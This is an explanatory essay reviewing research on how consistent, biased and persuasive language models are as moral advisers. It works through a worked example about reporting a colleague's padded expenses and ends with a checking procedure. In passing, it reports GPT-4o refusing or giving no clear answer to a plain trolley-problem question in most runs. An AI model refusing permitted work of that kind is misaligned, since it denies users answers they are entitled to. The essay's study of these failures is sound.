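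These figures are for the wrongness ratings, although Oliver and colleagues describe their study as a test of the models' explanations. They used software to check whether each sentence in the models' reasons matched the concern that the act violated, and between 62% and 76% of each model's sentences did. That doesn't measure whether a model gave the same reason each time, which Ana would need to know about factors that appear in some answers but not others. The prompt also told the models that their answers should reflect consistent moral reasoning, which may have made the answers more stable than they would be in an ordinary chat.

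Repeating a question on one afternoon also can't reveal changes a company makes later. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. The answer was yes in 30% of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026, but in only 14% of 100 runs nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. That gap is too large to be chance, and the answers were stable within each session. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed safety filters that operate outside the model, but he couldn't confirm this.

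### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The net score from one run can be written as

$$S_r = T + b + e_r$$

Here $T$ is the score the case deserves, $b$ is a bias that is the same in every run, and $e_r$ is the random error in run $r$. Averaging $n$ runs divides the typical size of the random error by $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. If every magnitude changes randomly by one point, Ana's net score typically moves by about 1.6 in a single table and about 0.7 in the average of five. If the model always shifts every magnitude one point against reporting, her average net score over a thousand tables is still −0.4.

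Taking a majority vote across runs can make a wrong answer more common. If a model wrongly recommends silence in 70% of its runs, the majority of five runs will recommend it about 84% of the time. Ana would see a more consistent answer and might take that as a reason to trust it.

Oh and Demberg, at Saarland University, found a bias of this kind in Kazuhiro Takemoto's earlier study of how language models answer the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas. The program that generated the dilemmas distributed the victims' attributes unevenly between the two options. When the two groups differed in size, choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group about three-quarters of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favour larger groups, with an effect of about 0.5.

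Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dilemmas so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either option. On this balanced set, two versions of OLMo, a small open model, showed almost no preference on many of the attributes, because they picked "Case 2" 96% and 99% of the time. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed preferences, but many differed from those in Takemoto's study. Repeating the original dilemmas would only have made the false preferences look more certain. Presenting each dilemma in both orders and averaging the results cancels out a preference for a position.

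Preferences about people can be just as repeatable. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, for bias based on protected attributes, such as age, race and disability, which discrimination laws often cover. The study also included clothing and looks. In two dilemmas, the models chose which of three people to help, by giving them a lift on a snowy night or a place in a boat. In the other two, they chose whom to harm, by throwing someone out of a falling balloon or hitting someone with a car whose brakes had failed. The people differed in one or two attributes, and the researchers collected 50,400 answers.

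Changing the attributes changed the models' choices. They tended to favour people described as "modest", "black", "good-looking" or "disabled", and to disfavour those described as "luxury", "yellow", "unpleasant-looking" or "non-disabled", although being good-looking gives nobody a stronger claim to a place in a boat. The models were most likely to avoid choosing when the people differed in gender, colour or race. The choices varied little across five rounds, so averaging them would not remove the preferences.

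However, the models may have favoured some of these items because of their position in the list. The paper lists clothing as modest, stylish and luxury, colour as black, white and yellow, and looks from good to unpleasant. In all three groups, the models favoured the first item and disfavoured the last. In the balloon scenario they mostly threw out "luxury" and "70", which come last in their groups, and in the car scenario they mostly hit "modest" and "8", which come first. Xu, Zhu and Yan used fixed prompts and don't mention shuffling the order. Position doesn't explain every preference, since the models favoured "disabled", the second item in its group. But until someone repeats the test with the order shuffled, it's unclear how much of the result reflects preferences about people rather than list position.

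A model that chooses each of two options equally often can still be biased. Blandfort and colleagues found that short cues moved models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In about 40% of the conditions where a model had seemed neutral about whom to save or which person fitted a description, cues towards one option had a different effect from matching cues towards the other. Even if Ana asks ten times and gets five recommendations each way, the model may be easier to push towards silence than towards reporting.

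### The same case in other words

Himmelreich was checking a 2025 claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Their study used one prompt for each of two dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. A strict utilitarian would sacrifice the one person in both dilemmas, because one death is better than five.

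The original prompts named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the footbridge equivalent, and required a yes or no. Himmelreich compared them with three variations that each changed one thing. One reversed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", another described the dilemma in full, and the third replaced "Should I …?" with "Is it morally permissible …?" The table shows how often four OpenAI models answered yes in 100 runs of each version.

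| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed order | Described in full | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley: GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley: o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley: o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
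| Footbridge: o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o said no to pulling the lever in only 17% of runs of the original prompt. In 69% it refused or gave no clear answer, which can look like an objection if no other prompt is tested. Himmelreich concludes that asking for personal advice triggered safety refusals, which hid that the model would otherwise approve of pulling the lever.

That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o said yes every time when the prompt described the dilemma in full. That version replaced only the opening line, so it presumably still asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o seems to refuse only when the prompt both asks for advice and names a famous problem without describing it.

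GPT-4o's answers to the footbridge dilemma are better evidence of an objection, because it answered no at least 97% of the time in all four versions. The two reasoning models answered consistently on the trolley problem but not on the footbridge. o3-mini refused to answer the original footbridge prompt 86% of the time, so its 2% figure is little evidence of what it would recommend if it answered.

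GPT-4o mini's jump to 92% could be reasonable in principle, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But the model may favour the word "yes". Himmelreich found that it answered "yes" to the trolley problem even when he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Cheung and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards "no", in other models.

Models' verdicts on everyday cases also depend on how the story is told. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, a language model rewrote the Reddit posts in several ways, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, but rerunning the unedited posts also produced disagreement in about 8.3% of cases. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%, well above the rerun rate.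 The models' instructions also changed to suit the third-person format, so the change of narrator may not explain all of these altered verdicts.

The researchers then kept the posts the same and varied only how they asked for a verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a message that developers use to set a model's behaviour, changed 22.5%. Reasoning models were not clearly more consistent, as 19.4% of their verdicts changed in a similar test.

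The paper calls these changes to the task the main cause of instability, but their effect isn't directly comparable with that of rewriting the posts, because the samples differed. To test the task changes, the researchers chose a smaller sample in which four verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the least likely to flip. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of verdicts that were prone to flipping.

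The largest change came from removing the instructions and letting the models respond freely. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of replies gave no verdict. Across all the changes to the task, verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them 1,715 times and the reverse 395 times. Random variation in a balanced sample would have produced more equal numbers. So a model that judges Ana fairly strictly in a forced-choice test may still be lenient when she tells it her story, and averaging several such chats won't make it stricter.

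Oh and Demberg tested wording more severely, with 16 versions of each driverless-car dilemma. They reversed the options, changed the punctuation or labels, and asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. This figure understates the model's stability, because one different answer out of 16 counts as a failure. On average, a change of wording altered 16% of its answers when the options kept the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% when the labels were "(A)" and "(B)". Some of those answers would have changed even without rewording, because the settings allowed random variation.

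The preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets changed least when the questions were reworded. The models also did well in control cases where one option killed people and the other killed nobody. So they could follow the instructions, and most of the instability came from having to weigh one group of victims against another, which Ana's question also requires.

### Details that shouldn't matter

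Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested what happens when a prompt includes an emotional detail with no bearing on the moral question. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, each set split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because those could excuse someone from their usual duties.

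The researchers placed each story before moral questions from three collections. In one collection, Scherrer and colleagues' set of clear and ambiguous choices, they put the word "Later" between the story and the choice. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. For each choice, they measured the probability that the model would pick the action that followed a moral rule over the one that broke it.

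Unpleasant stories lowered that probability by more than 30 percentage points, on average, for Llama 3.2 3B, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The paper's headline result compares unpleasant stories with no story at all, but every kind of story, including pleasant ones, made Llama more likely to break a rule. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most slightly more than 10 points for any model. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding an unrelated story before the question, whatever the story's mood.

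The mood itself did have some effect. In another collection, which asked whether everyday acts were wrong, unpleasant stories raised Qwen3 4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 15 points compared with neutral ones. GPT-4.1's answers changed much less, and most of the changes on the two collections about other people's behaviour were too small to distinguish from chance. Images had weaker effects than stories, and the largest average drop was about 1.6 points.

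Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger for two of them. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one example, Qwen3 4B considered whether an earlier experience with an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood and might influence the user's decision. This is a sensible way to predict the decision, but the question was what the user ought to do.

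Emotion can also be part of the case. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added an emotion such as pride or fear to descriptions of moral situations and asked seven models how acceptable the behaviour was. Positive and negative emotions moved the ratings in opposite directions, and the ratings of smaller models moved more. Human raters showed no such systematic shifts. If Ana writes that she is frightened of her colleague, her fear is some evidence of a threat, so it would make sense for a model to give retaliation a higher magnitude, but the same fear would be no reason to give honesty a lower one.

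### When the answer should change

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics have questioned whether such experiments are sound. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of trolley-style cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as it influenced other people's.

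This makes the models' failures less surprising, but not harmless. If a friend judges Ana's colleague harshly after a bad morning, it will help to ask another friend, who may have had a better one. Asking one model ten times doesn't remove its biases, because all ten answers share them, as do its answers to everyone else who words the question as Ana does.

Rewording a question sometimes adds relevant information. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* includes a post by a man who questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The post originally ended by asking whether he was wrong. When the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His actions were the same in both versions, but his girlfriend had complained of feeling judged, and the new sentence suggests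 that he isn't listening to her. A reader might reasonably blame him a little more for that, but hardly enough to explain the change in three of the four models.

Other additions should affect the answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* added details about consequences, emotions and relationships to cases where a model could follow a moral rule or break it. Most of the additions made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and details about consequences had the largest effect on average. Someone who thinks consequences matter would expect some such shift, and would consider a model rigid if its answer stayed the same when breaking a promise would save a life.

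A score for stability therefore needs to compare changes that shouldn't matter with changes that should. Suppose mentioning a late train moves Ana's net score by 0.5. The model is stable in a useful way if replacing the padded expenses with an emptied pension fund moves the score by 10, but not if that also moves it by only 0.5. For the same reason, the nearly identical reasoning profile that Kasat and colleagues found in every dilemma isn't reassuring. The intraclass correlation that Oliver and colleagues used makes this comparison, because it sets the variation between runs against the variation between acts. A model that rated every act 2 out of 4 would repeat itself perfectly, but the correlation couldn't be calculated because the ratings wouldn't vary.

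## How should an analysis be checked before it is used?

Ana could catch an absurd factor or a mistake in the sum by reading the table through and asking whether it makes sense. But this is a poor test of the rest, because readers tend to rate models' moral writing highly and to shift their views towards whatever it recommends.

### Why reading it over is not enough

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist advice column in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In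 a companion study, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of other people, though the differences were small.

Ratings like these measure what readers think of the points in front of them, so they reveal an important omission only if a reader happens to think of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such findings in Scientific American, given how hard the column's questions are. Readers may also fail to recognise expertise, as may have happened with the raters in Kilov and colleagues' study.

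An older study suggests that style plays a part. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one passage and a philosophy student wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student answers from a class of 68. Participants didn't know that a computer wrote any of the passages. On average, they agreed with GPT-4's passage in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student's, and called it the more intelligent in about three more. They saw no difference in compassion.

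After the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written half the passages, 80% of participants correctly identified its passages more than half the time. About 70% said that word choice gave them away, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style. The acts, which included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were also much easier to judge than Ana's problem, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 handled conflicting factors.

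A model's answer can also suggest more indecision than its choices show. In *Crocodile Tears* (2025), Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four models choices such as whether a company should spend a limited budget on worker safety or on reducing pollution. The models rated the difficulty of these choices at 4.69 on average, compared with 2.30 for choices between a moral value and an ordinary one, such as safety and profit. Yet they picked the same side in 52 of 60 trials.

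Hubbard and colleagues suspect that the models follow a rigid moral code that favours immediate human safety. But the side the models favoured was always listed as "option 1". When neither option had moral importance, the models chose option 1 in 26 trials and option 2 in three, and stayed neutral in the rest. The researchers don't mention reversing the order of the options, so a preference for whichever came first may explain part of the result. Someone reading a single answer wouldn't notice either pattern.

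Readers are also poor at discounting advice they have already seen. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed participants one of these answers with a trolley dilemma. The advice moved people's judgements in both the lever and footbridge versions, and in the footbridge version it changed which answer the majority gave. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

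When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgements they thought they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. The advice had apparently influenced most participants without their noticing.

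The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People may remember advice better when they agree with it, which would make the study overestimate its influence.

ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but the weakness is in the readers. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two later studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. Some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about making mistakes were easier to influence, which is a concern because they may also be the most likely to ask for a table.

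### Do better prompts help?

Users might try to avoid these problems with better prompts. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested 12 open models on four collections of moral questions, comparing prompts that asked only for an answer with three kinds that asked for reasoning.

| Prompt | Gain in accuracy over answering directly |
|---|---|
| Give reasons, then answer | 3.6 points |
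| Reason from a list of basic human values and from care ethics, which stresses relationships and need | 3.7 points |
| Reason from first principles (basic definitions and axioms) | 7.3 points |

Asking for reasons first helped, but the ethical framework added almost no further benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues had chosen this framework from 32 combinations of a value system and an ethical theory. In trials on two models, it averaged 62.7%, while the runner-up they name, which paired a theory of moral intuitions with duty-based ethics, averaged 62.3%. Scores varied by six or seven points, so the chosen framework may have come first largely by chance.

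They also report that their statistical model explains 92% of the variation in accuracy, and take this to confirm that the structure of the prompt is central. But the statistical model also includes which language model answered and which collection the question came from, and those two factors could explain most of the variation. They write in the introduction that small models gain most, but in the results that large models do.

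For Ana, the main problem is that the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the labels in each collection. The labels in one collection, the Value Kaleidoscope dataset, came from GPT-4. A prompt can improve agreement with such labels without making a list more complete or fairer to both sides. One of the prompts the researchers tried, a harm–benefit analysis, resembles a table of pros and cons, but their main discussion of the results doesn't mention how it performed.

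*Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to judging the analysis itself. GPT-4o graded answers from seven models, including its own, on analytic quality, breadth, depth, consistency and decisiveness. It ranked itself first, with 88.8 out of 100. However, the researchers say it had ranked itself in the middle or last in earlier comparisons, and that other graders produced similar rankings.

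OpenAI's models built to reason at length scored much higher than GPT-4. On one set of dilemmas, GPT-4 wrote 529 words and scored 65.5, o1 wrote 1,512 and scored 89.0, and Deep Research wrote 9,765 and scored 98.0. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, wrote about as much as its ordinary model, V3, and scored slightly lower (93.2 against 94.8). Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are related to how much detail a model gives. Adjusting for length didn't significantly change the ranking of the seven models, but most of their answers were already similar in length.

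The consistency grade has another weakness. Neuman and colleagues define consistency as giving the same reasoning when asked again, but they don't describe asking the models again for these grades. If GPT-4o saw only one set of answers from each model, it could judge only how consistent they sounded. So asking for reasons before a verdict is worthwhile, but a longer and more impressive analysis still needs testing.

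### A parliament of moral theories

A more ambitious proposal uses several moral theories to reach an answer. In 2021, Toby Newberry and Toby Ord described a moral parliament for people who are unsure which theory is right. Delegates representing the theories debate and vote, and those representing theories the person finds more plausible have more influence. Because the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, even a small group's votes are worth bargaining for, which encourages compromise.

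Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a version in which language models act as the delegates. It works in four steps:

1. Each delegate writes an answer that fits its own theory.
2. The delegates pass the answers round. Each one rewrites the others' answers to suit its theory better while keeping them acceptable to the rest.
3. Each delegate scores every finished answer from 0 to 1.
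4. The answer with the highest weighted total wins.

$$S(A) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(A)$$

Here $s_j(A)$ is the score delegate $j$ gives to answer $A$, and $w_j$ is the weight of the delegate's theory. Rewriting replaces debate, and the weighted sum replaces a vote.

Suppose three delegates with equal weights represent duties, outcomes and character. They give "report him now" 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, an average of 0.67. "Keep quiet" gets 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, an average of 0.27. While rewriting their answers, they arrive at a third option, in which Ana gives her colleague until Friday to correct his claims and reports him if he doesn't. This gets 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, an average of 0.80. The scores are invented, but they illustrate the best feature of the design, which is that it can recommend an option that wasn't in the question, unlike a table about whether to report him.

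The cap on the scores also stops a theory from overruling the others just because it assigns enormous stakes to a case. But the cap leaves a delegate no way to show that one case matters far more under its theory than another, and Ouwerx and colleagues want a parliament to be sensitive to stakes.

One study tested only the scoring step. Researchers showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for how well each fitted duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then had them score 20 more. The chatbots' typical error was 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 to 0.45 when they saw no examples and gave each answer a single score.

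That comparison favours the parliament because a single score can't match three different ones. If the right scores are 1, 0 and 0.6, any single number will be badly wrong for at least one theory. The examples may also account for much of the improvement. The test doesn't show whether the rewriting leads to sensible compromises or whether the winning answer is better than one model's ordinary reply.

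Ouwerx and colleagues also cite Newberry and Ord's theoretical concern that a parliament's choices can be circular. Given two options at a time, it might choose reporting over a private talk, a private talk over silence, and silence over reporting. If one language model plays every delegate, they may all share its biases.

Ana can still use part of the idea without building anything, by asking the model in separate conversations what someone who cared most about duties, outcomes or character would want her to consider. This may bring up points the model would otherwise leave out.

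### A checking procedure

The following steps target the main failures. Their order matters, because Ana should settle on her own magnitudes before she sees the model's.

1. Ask for the reasons on each side in separate conversations, without numbers or a verdict.
2. Verify the factual claims at their source.
3. Merge factors that overlap.
4. Write down your own magnitudes.
5. Ask the model for a full analysis, and ask the mirrored question in a new conversation.
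6. Repeat both questions in other words and with other models.
7. Remove each factor in turn.
8. Record what would change the verdict.

Asking for each side separately guards against a list that the model writes to support a conclusion. The evidence for this is indirect. Results from Zhu and Lazar and from Samway and colleagues support asking for reasons before a verdict, but neither study used separate conversations for the two sides. Asking separately also risks false balance, because the model will find reasons for silence even in a clear case, so Ana shouldn't treat the number of reasons on each side as evidence.

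The facts can be checked against the company's expenses policy, the expense claims themselves, and what happened to other employees who padded theirs. Another chatbot doesn't count as a source. Aharoni and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted court briefs citing cases that language models had made up. Checking the facts needs little experimental support, since a statement about the policy is either right or wrong, but it can't settle the moral entries.

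Suppose the confidence levels in Ana's table assume that her colleague is padding his claims. That assumption can easily decide the case. If there is only an 80% chance that he is, the pros fall from 9.4 to 7.5 and the net score from +3.5 to +1.6. Below about 63%, the net score turns negative and the verdict reverses. This calculation still favors reporting too much, because it leaves out the injustice of accusing an innocent man.

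Merging overlapping factors prevents double counting. The arithmetic supports this step, but only Ana can decide which factors overlap, and if she merges them carelessly, she could drop a harm that belongs on the list.

The best reason for Ana to write down her own magnitudes first comes from Krügel and colleagues, whose participants couldn't reconstruct what they would have thought without the advice. Ana may not be able to either once she has seen a 5 beside honesty, though this is an inference, because the experiment tested verdicts rather than magnitudes. Writing her numbers first also doesn't correct her own biases, so if she dislikes her colleague, she may still give his job a 3.

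A second person's numbers would help with that, as long as nobody hides the disagreement by averaging the two sets. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to weigh four medical duties from an ethicist's ratings of example cases. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and its advice approximated one person's opinion. If Ana and a friend fill in the same table and get opposite verdicts, she has learned that the answer depends on whose values she uses.

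Asking the mirrored question reveals the pull towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, but it doesn't reveal omission bias. To test for that, Ana needs to ask about a version of the case where the report goes ahead unless she stops it. If the question has two named options, she should also swap their order, since the study of worker safety and pollution left out that check.

Repeating the question shows how much the answer depends on chance and wording. There is good evidence that both affect the answer, and Aharoni and colleagues recommend varying prompts, samples and models in research for the same reason. But a few repeats can miss the variation. If a model recommends reporting in 80% of conversations, all five of Ana's conversations would recommend it about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and she would not see the other answer.

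Asking several models is not a fully independent check. Neuman and colleagues wrote six new dilemmas and put them to seven models. Of the 42 answers, 34 matched the most common choice for their dilemma. The researchers had expected similar answers because the models learned from much the same text, so agreement may reflect a shared bias. Disagreement is more informative, particularly because the models' stated confidence doesn't reliably drop when they disagree. On the one dilemma where they split four to three, their average confidence was still 8.0 out of 10.

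### Removing one factor at a time

Ana can do the simplest form of the removal test on paper, by crossing out one line and adding up the rest.

| Factor removed | Net score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | Report him |
| Stops the loss | −0.1 | Keep quiet, by a hair |
| Clears other staff of suspicion | +1.7 | Report him |
| Honesty | −0.5 | Keep quiet |
| He may lose his job | +6.5 | Report him |
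| Loyalty | +5.6 | Report him |
| Retaliation | +4.3 | Report him |

Removing honesty from the list lowers the pros from 9.4 to 5.4, just below the cons at 5.9. Removing "stops the loss" also puts the pros below the cons, but Ana can find out whether the false claims are continuing and whether a report would end them. Once she has confirmed both, the result depends on one judgement, that honesty requires her to speak up when nobody has asked.

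The exact magnitude of honesty hardly matters. If she lowers it from 5 to 1, the net score is still +0.3, and the verdict flips only when the magnitude falls below about 0.6. So she needs to decide whether honesty counts as a separate reason at all, rather than whether it deserves a 4 or a 5.

Removing one item from the list at a time can mislead when several items must be accepted or rejected together, as honesty and loyalty must be for a strict utilitarian. In that case, it makes sense to remove both at once, which leaves the verdict unchanged.

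Ana should also run the test on her own magnitudes. Suppose that before seeing the model's table she had given honesty a 3, clearing the other staff of suspicion a 5, the job a 7, loyalty a 2 and retaliation a 3, and had agreed with the model about the loss. With the same confidence levels, her net score is +2.9. Removing honesty leaves +0.5, so her verdict no longer depends on honesty. Removing either the loss (−0.7) or the suspicion of other staff (−0.1) now flips the verdict, and she can investigate both.

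The test on paper checks only the table. To learn whether the fact affects the model's advice, Ana has to delete it from her description and ask again several times, each time in a new conversation. Neither test can reveal a factor missing from the list. The arithmetic is certain, but it is only a reasonable proposal that people decide better after doing it.

The last step is to record what would change the verdict. Ana might write that she won't report him if the policy allows estimated claims, if he has already repaid the money, or if the chance that he is padding his claims drops below 63%. This record makes it harder for her to explain away an awkward fact later, and she can compare it with her opinion after another conversation with the model. It can't include facts she hasn't thought of.

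### Matching the checks to the use

Asking two models two questions, each in three wordings, already takes 12 conversations, which is too many for most decisions. The amount of checking worth doing depends on what the analysis is for.

If Ana only wants a checklist of things to think about, she can stop after the first two steps and ignore the numbers. The main danger is then a missing factor, since a weak one takes only a moment to consider. She should therefore ask the model for factors from several viewpoints and add any that only she knows about.

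An argument for a person to weigh needs more checking, because a reader may adopt its conclusion along with its reasons. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Practically Prompted* was a public trial of this use. Between 30 June and 12 August 2025, the institute published four ethical analyses of news stories by OpenAI's o3, on a test for miscarriage risk, Europe's voluntary code for AI companies, online age checks, and facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival. Each time, the model chose the story and wrote about it from the same prompt. Nobody edited the posts, but each appeared with a short, separate commentary by a person. Announcing the series on the institute's blog, Practical Ethics, the organisers said that a more involved prompt would give better results, but that they wanted to see what simple instructions could produce.

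In its own review, the Uehiro Oxford Institute praised the model for choosing morally important stories, reporting the facts accurately and making an argument in about 650 words. It also found that the ethical arguments had no references, and that the model tended to use neat three-part frameworks without explaining why those parts suited the case. The post on facial recognition, for example, applied tests of necessity, proportionality and equality. A table with three pros and three cons warrants the same suspicion, because its neat structure may come from the model's tendencies rather than from the problem.

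Publishing the text unedited lets readers see what the model did, and commentators can point out what it missed, though they can also overlook gaps. The review doesn't report whether the commentaries changed what readers thought. Labelling the text as a model's work is weak protection, because the label made little difference to participants in the ChatGPT experiment. Krügel and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot for alternative arguments, but they didn't test this. Commentators who wrote down their own view of the story before reading the post would be more likely to notice what it left out.

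An analysis needs the most checking when its score triggers an action, as when a company uses the net score to decide which misconduct complaints to investigate. Nobody weighs the reasons in each case, so the company has to test the whole system beforehand on cases where it controls the details. Checking a small sample of tables gives weak evidence even about the tables themselves. If a manager finds no faults in 20 randomly chosen tables, the true share of faulty ones could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 tables with no faults.

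The company should also exclude close cases from the automatic rule. In Ana's table, random shifts of one in every magnitude typically move the score by 1.6 points. With that much variation, a score between about −3 and +3 could easily have had the opposite sign. A person should decide those cases, preferably before seeing the score. Hubbard and colleagues go further and suggest that developers could have models point out moral ambiguity without giving a recommendation.

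Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the philosophy journal *Ethics* refuses submissions that an AI wrote or co-wrote because AI tools can't take responsibility. An employee under investigation has more at stake than a journal's readers, so the company should name a person who can explain each decision without citing the score and who has the authority to reverse it.
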